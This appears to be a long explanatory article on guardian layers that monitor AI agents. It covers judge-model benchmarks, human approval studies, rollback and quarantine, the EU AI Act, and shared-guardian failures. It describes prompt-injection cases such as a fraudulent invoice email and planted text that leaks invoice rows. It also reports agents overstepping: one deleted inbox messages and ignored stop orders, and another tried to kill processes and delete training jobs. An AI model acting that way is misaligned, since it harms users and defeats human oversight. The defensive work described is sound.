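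Codex and Qwen Code let through slightly more actions that they should have blocked when the researchers gave them a stronger judge from the same company. Claude Code's misses fell to 1 in 24 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, but only because the model refused all 197 requests for a reasoned verdict, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In another test, false blocks on 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

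The verdicts were also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's default judge assess the same 24 actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. With so few actions, the percentages are only rough, but the improvement from stating the limits is too large to be chance.

Claude Code withholds tool results from its judge, but they can contain information the judge needs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in the result of an earlier search. Once the limits were explicit, adding tool results to a common test procedure cut misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4%. The test included no planted text aimed at the judge, so it measured the benefit of tool results but not the risk. Having a program look up the owner would provide most of the benefit with much less exposure to such text.

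The other result comes from Codex, whose judge rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. Even with the limits stated, the judge approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Some of those approvals might well be correct under the threshold formula, which is a good reason not to apply the formula to everything. A user who states a limit has already made that decision, so the guardian should weigh consequences only for what the user left open.

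### MAS-Guard and teams of agents

Auto mode covers some of the ways agents work together. When a Claude Code agent hands part of a job to a helper, the classifier checks the assignment first. Otherwise the assignment would look like a user's request, and everything the helper did to fulfil it would seem authorised. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews its work and adds a warning to the helper's report if necessary.

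Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, extend judging to whole teams, including agents from other companies whose inner workings the guardian can't inspect. Their system, developed at Oracle, has three parts:

- **A-Guard** runs inside each agent whose software allows it. It uses three specialised judges. One looks for manipulative instructions in the user's messages, one looks for planted instructions in tool results, and one checks whether the user's request supports an action that would change something.
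- **Agent Charters** describe each agent's role, what it may do, and what it may send and receive.
- **The Control Plane** records which agents may contact one another and enforces the charters. A program checks routes, message formats and permitted abilities, while a judge model checks whether the content of a message fits the charter.

The judges all use Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT, a fairly small open-weight model, whatever model the agents use. Each check can result in allowing the action, advising the agent, asking the user or blocking the action. If the checks disagree, the strictest result applies. This is cautious, but it increases false blocks, since three independent judges that each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions would together block almost 3%.

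The researchers tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks. These are the attack success rates for agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra:

| Benchmark | What it tests | No guardian | MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Malicious instructions that spread through a team | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| TAMAS | Agents that collude, impersonate others or follow planted text | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| AgentLeak | Leaks of private information in office work | 23.1% | 5.0% |
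| OmniLeak | Leaks from a database through a team (average severity) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| OverThink | Text that makes one agent waste effort on needless reasoning | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Attacks that make one agent use a malicious tool | 44.6% | 13.2% |
| All six | | 27.1% | 4.8% |

The overall reduction was 82.3% for this model, 86.3% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 71.5% for Grok-4.3. Guarded and unguarded agents had success rates on harmless tasks that differed by no more than the margin of error, so a small drop in success could have gone undetected.

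The headline figure depends heavily on the OverThink benchmark, which supplies about 35% of the attack cases and more than half of the overall reduction. A successful OverThink attack wastes computing time, which most users would mind much less than a leak or a theft. Without OverThink, the attack success rate still falls by roughly two thirds, from about 23% to 7.5%.

The researchers also switched parts off to measure what each contributes. With A-Guard alone, the overall success rate fell from 27.1% to 7.8%. Adding the judge that checks messages against the charters lowered it to 5.1%. Adding the program's checks as well brought it to 4.8%, but this last drop is within the margin of error. The program's checks alone barely helped, lowering the rate only to 26.4%.

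The charter judge was most useful for teams of agents. It cut the attack success rate from 23.8% to 12.0% on ACIArena and from 10.2% to 4.4% on AgentLeak. In one case from TAMAS, a task to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The request had the correct route and format, and A-Guard allowed it, but the charter judge blocked it because it exceeded the agent's role.

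The weak result for the program's checks is poor evidence against fixed rules in general, because these checks covered only who may contact whom, in what format and with which abilities. Most attacks in the benchmarks presumably used permitted routes and the correct format. Fixed rules can also check other facts, such as where an account number came from. FIDES, a rival defence of this kind, keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. It cut attack success to 1.2% on ACIArena and to zero on AgentLeak, better than MAS-Guard on both. However, its overall attack success rate was higher than MAS-Guard's, at 8.2%, and it reduced the agents' success on harmless tasks.

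The charters probably suited these tests better than they would suit real use, because an AI coding agent wrote them from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. The samples did not overlap with the test cases, but a real user's tasks vary more than a benchmark's. Kachuee and colleagues also assume that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy.

A-Guard might find nothing wrong with the invoice, since the email need not contain a planted instruction and the user did ask the banking agent to pay invoices. A charter could catch the fraud if it allowed the mail agent to report that an invoice had arrived but not to supply the account number for a payment. The banking agent would then have to use the number it already had, and the £1,900 would go to the firm's old account. Whoever wrote the charter would have to think of that restriction, just as they would when writing a fixed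 rule.

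## What the layer does with a risky action: block, ask, undo or stop

Once a rule or a judge model has flagged the £1,900 payment, the layer still has to do something about it. A flat refusal protects the money, but the user may really owe it, and the agent may look for another way to pay. These are the main responses, from the mildest to the most forceful:

1. Allow the action and log it. The user can find out later what happened, but the log does nothing to prevent it.
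2. Ask the agent to replan. The layer refuses the call, gives a reason, and leaves the agent to find another way of doing the job.
3. Ask the user. The layer holds the call until the user approves or refuses it.
4. Delay the action. The layer holds the call for a set time, say 24 hours, during which the user can cancel it.
5. Reverse the action. The layer restores the earlier state after the action has taken effect.
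6. Withdraw permissions. The agent keeps working but loses some of its powers, such as paying anyone new.
7. Quarantine the agent. The layer stops everything the agent is doing and cuts it off from its tools and from other agents.

Withdrawing permissions and quarantine affect all of an agent's later work, so they usually need more evidence than one odd request.

### Choosing by stakes, reversibility and reach

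Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups, bases the need for monitoring on three factors: how serious a failure could be (stakes), how easily someone could correct it (reversibility), and what the agent's design lets it do (affordances), such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions.

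The framework is about how much monitoring an agent needs, but the same factors suggest a rule for choosing a response:

- If the stakes are low and the action is reversible, allow it and log it.
- If the stakes are high but the action is reversible, save a copy of whatever it will change, allow it, and reverse it if a later check finds a problem.
- If the stakes are high and the action is irreversible, hold it. Ask the agent to replan if a safer route exists, and otherwise ask the user.
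- If the agent itself seems hijacked or keeps retrying a blocked action, withdraw the permissions involved. The wider its reach, the sooner the layer should quarantine it.

Reversibility lowers L, the loss from wrongly allowing an action, in the threshold formula. If the layer can restore a deleted folder with £5 worth of time, L is about £5, however valuable the folder is. This holds only if somebody notices the mistake while a copy still exists.

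The rule doesn't cover the many actions that are irreversible but minor. Partnership on AI lists sending communications as irreversible, along with deleting data and initiating financial transactions. A guardian that held every irreversible action would hold every email, so it has to let low-stakes actions through.

The layer should hold the £1,900 payment, because the stakes are high and the user might not get the money back. Replanning is a poor choice, because the agent would most likely ask the mail agent about the account, and the mail agent would find the answer in the fraudster's email. The layer should instead ask the user, who can phone the firm. If the user doesn't answer before the due date, the layer should keep holding the payment, since £10 in time and late fees is much less than £1,900.

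The layer should also withdraw the banking agent's permission to pay that one account, but still let the electricity bill go through. Quarantining the agent would be excessive, because it only did what its user asked. If it then tried to pay the same account through another tool, the layer should suspend all the agent's payments.

### How well people review prompts

Asking the user to approve doubtful actions works badly when it happens often. Anthropic published the largest test of this in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, but the command never ran.

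The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. If the layer asked about every call, someone whose agents make 300 tool calls a day would pass 50 prompts before noon.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both reviewers would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the commands that auto mode had allowed would have no less to read, and the commands they were looking for would be even rarer.

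The pattern is similar in ordinary use, where Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. According to Anthropic, 62% have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with checks off.

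*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that automatic approval contributed to problems in 80 of 290 reports about agents and users' files, and uninformative prompts contributed in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

The August study has several weaknesses as a measure of human oversight. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an owner. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was measuring its own product shortly before making it the default. Anthropic also reports no false-block rate from the study for either the people or auto mode, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of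 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how people would treat a request to send £1,900 of their own money.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who approve actions manually.

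People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, a share that would be very unusual in real life.

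A second group in that study had a setup closer to a guardian. A model cleared 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since 84% of the group were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Without that action, participants still approved 40%, including letting the agent read private messages. If a guardian refers everything suspicious to the user, the user may approve a large share of the overreaching actions it detects.

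### What makes a prompt worth reading

The most important condition is probably that requests for approval are rare. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans arrive less often and describe the whole job, though users may also reject more of them because they contain more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval of whole plans as one way to reduce prompts. Another way is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox. Anthropic found that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

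Letting users write standing rules in advance may help less than it seems. A third group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the actions came up, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action. Yan recruited some of its members separately, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

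The content of the approval prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests that looked harmless in isolation. In one test, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename is ordinary, so a conventional approval prompt contains nothing suspicious.

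Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence in plain words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

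Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The plain statement of consequences may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had more reason to be alert than ordinary users do. Even with the best prompt, they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A good prompt takes 33 seconds to read, so 300 prompts a day would take almost three hours. At its March rate, auto mode would flag 1.2 harmless calls a day. If the layer asked only about those and the occasional harmful call, the user would spend about a minute a day reading prompts.

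A useful prompt for the invoice might read: "Pay £1,900 to an account you have never paid before? The account number came from an email on Tuesday. You cancelled this order on Monday." These facts have to come from the layer's own records, because a hijacked banking agent could describe the payment as routine. Hossain and colleagues built their prompts with data from a monitor that records the agent's actual calls and traces what went into each file. They also tie each approval to the exact details the user reviewed, so an agent can't get approval for one account and pay another.

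The user's answer, like the confirmation in the payment rule, has to travel through a channel the agent can't write to. If an agent controls the user's laptop, it may be able to click "approve" there, so the guardian should ask on the user's phone.

When the records are enough to decide whether an action is allowed, the layer may do better to block without asking. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, the monitor blocked anything it identified as a violation or couldn't trace. With one agent, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

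### Reversing an action

A rollback returns things to the way they were before an action. For changes that the layer controls, such as edits to files or calendars, it could work like this:

1. Before each action, the layer saves a copy of whatever the action will change.
2. It records the actions in order, including which ones relied on the results of others.
3. When it finds a problem, it holds new actions that involve the same files or entries.
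4. It undoes the recorded actions from last to first. For effects outside its control, it requests an offsetting action, such as a cancellation or a refund.
5. It tells the user what it could not undo.

Tether avoids much of this work by keeping a command's changes in a disposable layer until they pass the check. This works for files on one computer, but not for actions on outside systems, such as booking a hotel.

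*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist after irreversible actions. Undoing an action is also harder once other agents have relied on it. If one agent puts a meeting on the wrong day and another buys a train ticket for it, correcting the calendar doesn't refund the ticket. The layer can find the ticket only if it recorded that the purchase relied on the calendar entry, and by then the railway may no longer refund it.

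### Stopping an agent

Telling an agent to stop may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. The layer therefore has to stop an agent at the enforcement points, which can refuse the agent's calls even if it ignores the instruction.

Stopping at the wrong moment can do damage too. If an agent changing a flight has cancelled the old booking but not yet made the new one, stopping it immediately leaves the user with no flight. Letting the agent finish might be safer, unless it has been hijacked.

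Stopping some systems can be dangerous. An agent that drives a car can't just stop sending commands on a motorway, and one that controls a house's heating shouldn't switch everything off in freezing weather. The guardian may also have to prevent an agent from shutting down other work. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of software containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

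Designers therefore need to choose a safe state for each kind of task before an agent starts it. For the car, this might mean being parked at the roadside. For the flight, it might mean still holding the old booking, so the agent should confirm the new booking before cancelling the old one.

A quarantine could then proceed as follows:

1. The enforcement points refuse new calls from the agent and its helpers.
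2. The layer stops any programs they have started, except those it needs to reach the safe state.
3. It completes, cancels or holds each unfinished transaction.
4. It revokes the agent's credentials and those of its helpers.
5. It warns the user's other agents not to rely on recent messages or notes from the quarantined agent.
6. It preserves the log and gives the user a list of what remains unfinished.

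If the layer revoked every credential first, it might lose the ability to cancel a half-made booking. A credential broker avoids this by letting the layer keep the credentials after the agent loses access. Sentry's hardware quarantine would help cut off the agent, but a component that understands the task still has to deal with the unfinished booking.

A kill switch also needs a trigger. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that when agents work in unfamiliar situations, designers often can't specify in advance which events should trip it. A count of refusals is one trigger that requires little foresight.

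### Limits on repeated denials

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The online guide *Claude Code Auto Mode* adds that approving one of these prompts resets the counts, and that a session running without a user stops instead of asking.

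The limit on consecutive blocks rarely triggers by chance. If 0.4% of harmless calls were falsely blocked and the errors were independent, three false blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three calls. In practice the errors are related, because an agent often tries something similar after a false block. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest either a persistent agent or a judge that keeps making the same mistake, and both deserve attention. The limit of 20 is easier to reach by chance, since a session of 5,000 harmless calls would produce about that many false blocks.

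A limit also restricts how many attempts an agent gets. If each harmful attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting past the judge, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. For a payment to a stranger, a guardian could reasonably stop the agent after the first refusal.

The fallback to manual approval is questionable, because it hands the decision to the weaker reviewer when there is most reason for suspicion. People may look more carefully after three blocks than in a routine session, but the August study did not test this. If the user approves out of habit, the agent also gets a fresh set of attempts. For household agents, it would probably be better to suspend the task and show the user one summary of everything the layer refused. Deny rules set in advance remain in force either way, because Claude Code applies them in every mode.

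Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its study if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to read each change, which was not the testers' situation.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or affect access to jobs. An agent that pays one household's bills would probably fall outside this category, though a bank's lending agent could fall within it. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to:

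- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

An automated guardian can help with most of these, and Article 14 explicitly allows the system's provider to build oversight measures into it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people can exercise much of their oversight before an agent acts, by setting its rules and values and specifying when it must refer a decision to a person. They would then review what it did and revise the rules. This fits a guardian layer well because nobody can usefully approve 300 calls a day.

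But the guardian can't be the overseer by itself. Article 14 refers to "natural persons", and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly concludes that records can be evidence of oversight but do not fulfil the duty. The most plausible reading is that a guardian can do the routine checking if a competent person sets its rules, can understand its decisions, and has the power to overrule it and stop the agents.

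Adding a person who approves everything would not be enough either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that the law requires someone who can override the system, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that rubber-stamping provides no meaningful oversight. By that standard, a reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts is a weak basis for compliance. A company also can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer, because human involvement doesn't change a system's classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

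Rules set in advance carry a similar risk. Baum and colleagues warn that written rules and regular reviews can create an illusion of control if nobody uses them to change what the agent does. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 may not suit agents, because it assumes that people can follow agents' behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt or reverse it. The paper also finds that providers must design oversight measures, but the organisations that use the systems have no clear duty to implement them.

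These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says the draft standard prEN 18229-1 is meant to turn the oversight rule into practical requirements. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of the high-risk standards, on quality management, so for now companies designing a guardian have to work from the general wording of Article 14.

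## How one shared guardian becomes a single point of failure

A company that designs a guardian will probably connect all its agents to the same one, and a household with a mail agent, a shopping agent and a banking agent has good reason to do likewise. A shared guardian can fail all the agents behind it in five main ways:

| Failure | Cause | How it spreads | What the user suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
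| Outage | The guardian crashes, loses its connection or becomes too slow | Every agent waits for the same answer | No working agents, or agents that nothing checks |
| Faulty update | The maker sends out a bad rule, file or model | Every copy installs it within minutes | Crashes, mass false blocks, or harmful actions that pass unnoticed |
| Shared blind spot | The rules or the judge model misjudge one kind of action | A trick that works on one user works on all of them | Losses without any alarm |
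| Capture | An attacker takes over the guardian or steals its keys | One break-in reaches every account behind the guardian | Theft, exposure of private records, and a log the user can't trust |
| Loss of care elsewhere | Developers and users rely on the guardian and drop their own checks | Slowly, from one product to the next | Nothing else catches what the guardian misses |

### Outages, failing open and failing closed

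When the guardian is down, the enforcement points must either block every tool call (fail closed), which stops the agents until the guardian returns, or let the calls through unchecked (fail open).

Suppose the agents and the guardian are each available 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent. A year has 8,760 hours.

- **Failing closed:** the user has service only when both are working, which is 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8001% of the time. The other 0.1999% comes to about 17.5 hours a year without service.
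- **Failing open:** the user loses service only when the agents themselves are down, about 8.8 hours a year. The agents run unchecked whenever they are up and the guardian is down. That is 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.0999% of the time, or about another 8.8 hours.

The assumption that outages are independent is questionable, because the agents and the guardian may run on the same cloud service. If they always went down together, the user would lose only 8.8 hours a year under either policy, and the agents would never run unchecked.

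Failing open, or letting calls through unchecked when the guardian is down, adds little risk if outages happen at random. Someone whose agents make 300 tool calls a day would have about 109 unchecked calls a year, during 8.8 hours of downtime. If 1 call in 1,000 were harmful, and the guardian would have missed 17% of those anyway, failing open would let through one extra harmful call about every 11 years. The same guardian would miss about 19 a year while working normally. The main argument against failing open is that outages may not be random. An attacker who can cause or notice an outage will time harmful calls to arrive during it.

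The threshold formula for blocking can also guide this choice. When the guardian is down, the layer can't assess individual calls, so the probability of harm is the share of calls of that kind that are harmful. If that share is 1 in 1,000, failing closed makes sense when a harmful action would cost more than 999 times as much as a delay. A £20,000 house deposit meets that condition if a delay costs £10, but a calendar entry doesn't. The £1,900 invoice doesn't either, at 190 times the cost of a delay. But payments to new accounts are probably harmful much more often than 1 in 1,000, and a rate of about 1 in 190 would be enough to justify failing closed on the invoice. The enforcement point can treat payments differently from other calls only if it can recognise them without the guardian.

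Microsoft describes a monitor that fails open in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents. Before an agent acts, Copilot Studio sends the planned action, the user's prompt and the chat history to an outside monitor, which has one second to reply. If no reply arrives in time, the agent proceeds as if the action had been approved. Some versions let an administrator choose to block the action instead.

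With such a short deadline, a slow guardian has the same effect as having no guardian. A judge model that reasons before it answers could easily need more than a second, so the difficult cases may be the most likely to go unchecked.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, whose sensor runs on each customer's computers and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike released new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew them at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the rules reached more than 8 million Windows systems and sent them into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Television stations went off air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike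 reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to the sensor. The definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests didn't reveal this, because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input. The first rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers did the same, and they worked.
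3. On 19 July one new rule required a specific value in the 21st input. CrowdStrike's validator, a program that checks rules before release, wrongly assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 and passed the rule.
4. The sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike relied on a test suite, a stress test, a validator and four successful releases, but none of them had tested a rule that used the missing input. This is a common-cause failure, in which one wrong assumption makes several safeguards fail together.

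The rules also reached customers faster than the sensor's own code. CrowdStrike gave each new version of the sensor to its staff first and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released the rules without these stages. A guardian's maker will be tempted to do the same, because a new rule or a reworded instruction to the judge model looks like a small edit, even though it can change what happens to every user's payments.

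CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules after little more than an hour, but this protected only the computers that had not yet received them. The company reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the error.

The comparison with an AI guardian is weak in one important respect, because Falcon's crash brought down the whole computer. Its sensor runs partly in the kernel, where it can monitor activity across the system and start before other programs. If a guardian on its own server failed, normally only the agents would stop, and the user could still pay a bill by hand.

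A crash is obvious, but a bad update to a guardian might instead change its verdicts without producing an error message. If an edit led the judge model to treat "pay this month's invoices" as consent to pay new accounts, users might first learn of it from their bank statements weeks later. CrowdStrike's failure is good evidence of how fast a faulty update can spread, but people would probably take longer to notice an update like this one.

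### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of its services uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and site owners can block requests based on that score. The model relies on a file of traits, or "features", which Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly.

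Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The software that handled traffic had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software failed when it read it. The trouble began at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. An outage lasting from 11:20 to 17:06 would use up about two thirds of the yearly downtime allowed for a guardian with 99.9% availability.

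The same file caused different failures in two versions of Cloudflare's software. The newer version returned error pages. The older one stayed up but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. Sites on the older version that didn't use the score were unaffected. One bad update could make a guardian fail in either way, depending on how each enforcement point treats a missing or nonsensical verdict.

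Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and the company's separately hosted status page coincidentally went down at the same time. The failures came and went because only part of the database was producing bad files. A guardian's operator could easily have similar trouble telling an attack from a fault. A sudden rise in blocked actions might mean that someone is attacking the agents or that the guardian is broken, and the operator should lift the blocks only if the guardian is broken.

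Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot-detection tool, which was down. If users have to go through the guardian to switch it off, an outage could likewise leave them unable to do so.

ThousandEyes, Cisco's network monitoring service, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the outage affected. Agents and guardians that depend on those companies' models could therefore have had trouble at the same time, even if they ran on different clouds.

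This was one of two major Cloudflare outages within six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026). Cloudflare has since reviewed how its critical products fail. Where possible, they now fall back to the last working configuration. Otherwise, they fail open or closed depending on the case.

The outage mostly stopped traffic, so it is little evidence of what happens when a protective system lets everything through. The nearest example was Cloudflare's email filter, which lost access to one source of sender reputation data and kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers. Bot detection is also a much narrower job than judging whether a payment is what the user wanted.

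The two companies' failures are famous because they were so large, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Cloudflare called this outage its worst since 2019, which suggests that failures on this scale are rare even for a company that updates its filters every few minutes.

### One guard or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 agents each have their own guard, and each guard independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. Now suppose the agents share one guard with the same 1% chance. The average number of unprotected agents is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 in both cases, but the results are distributed very differently:

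| | 1,000 separate guards | One shared guard |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unprotected agents | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that every agent is protected | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are unprotected | Effectively zero | 1% |

On more than 99% of days, between 3 and 20 agents will be unprotected if each agent has its own guard. A shared guard protects every agent on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day it leaves them all unprotected at once.

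A thousand thefts are probably more than 100 times as bad as 10, which would make the shared guardian the worse of the two arrangements. A bank's fraud team that can deal with 10 cases in a day may need weeks for 1,000. Thieves will also put more effort into an opening that exposes everyone.

Suppose total harm grows with the square of the number of unprotected agents. The average of that square is about 110 for separate guards (the squared average, 100, plus a variance of 9.9) and 10,000 for the shared guard (0.01 × 1,000²). To keep average harm no higher than with separate guards, the shared guard could fail on only about 1 day in 9,100, so it would need to be about 90 times more reliable than each separate guard. A professionally run service may well be several times more reliable than one a household maintains, but 90 times would be hard to achieve.

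A household with three agents is better off sharing one guard if a single unprotected agent is enough to cause a serious loss. The chance that at least one agent is unprotected is about 3% with separate guards and 1% with a shared one, although a shared guard's failure leaves all three unprotected together. The extra danger of a mass failure falls largely on banks, the guardian's maker and everyone waiting in the same queue for a refund. Individual customers therefore have little reason to pay more to avoid it, and the market may become more concentrated than is good for users as a group.

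The weakest assumption is that separate guards fail independently. Each computer running Falcon had its own sensor, yet more than 8 million of these sensors failed together because they installed the same rules. If a tenth of each guard's 1% risk came from a shared cause, such as an update, there would be a 0.1% chance of losing all 1,000 at once. Buying 1,000 copies of the same guardian therefore gives much less protection than the table suggests.

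### A blind spot that every agent shares

A guardian can expose all its users to the same attack even when it works as its maker intended. Suppose a judge model misses 17% of harmful actions, and a fraudster tries the same trick on 1,000 users. If the misses are random, about 170 users lose money. If the judge always misses this trick but reliably catches most others, all 1,000 do. A test that averages over many tricks could give the same miss rate in both cases, so the miss rate alone isn't enough to estimate the risk of sharing one judge.

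Real judges seem to make both random errors and errors that are the same for every user. Some misses by Claude Code's default judge were random, since its verdicts varied when Yang and colleagues repeated the same test. But Claude Code also doesn't send file edits inside a project to the judge, so every user with the default settings has the same gap.

The user gets no warning. The guardian logs the fraudulent payment as approved, which might make it harder to persuade the bank that something went wrong.

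Sharing one guardian does make its blind spots easier to find. If 1,000 users each lose £1,900 to the same trick, the maker of a shared guardian receives 1,000 complaints about it, while the makers of separate guardians may each receive only a few. By the time the complaints arrive, though, most of the money may be gone.

### Capture by an attacker

Attackers have already broken into central components of AI systems. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that connects applications to AI models from many providers. It often holds the keys to those models, so it resembles a guardian that keeps credentials for its agents.

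In March 2026 attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM's software, built to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers that ran them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that they were available for about 40 minutes, but it advises anyone who installed the software during a window of more than five hours to check for signs of compromise. The training-data company Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). LiteLLM's hosted service and its official packaged gateway were not affected.

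LiteLLM believes the compromise originated in a security scanner that it used when preparing releases. Adding security tools to protect a guardian can also expose it, because each tool with access to the guardian gives attackers another way in.

A separate flaw in the gateway followed in April. The Hacker News reported in *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) that attackers were exploiting it within 36 hours of its disclosure. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the flaw could give an outsider access to the gateway and the credentials it manages.

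The clearest case of a captured gateway is a break-in at one LiteLLM installation, which Microsoft (2026) investigated and reported in August. The intruders obtained keys for model providers, keys the gateway had issued to its users, and configuration data. They also used the machine's computing power and left a way to get back in. Microsoft concluded that the break-in did broader damage than one at an ordinary application would have, because of the gateway's role.

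Attackers are still interested in such targets. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to look for gateways reachable from the internet. Amazon detected the campaign with decoy servers. Little is known about any victims.

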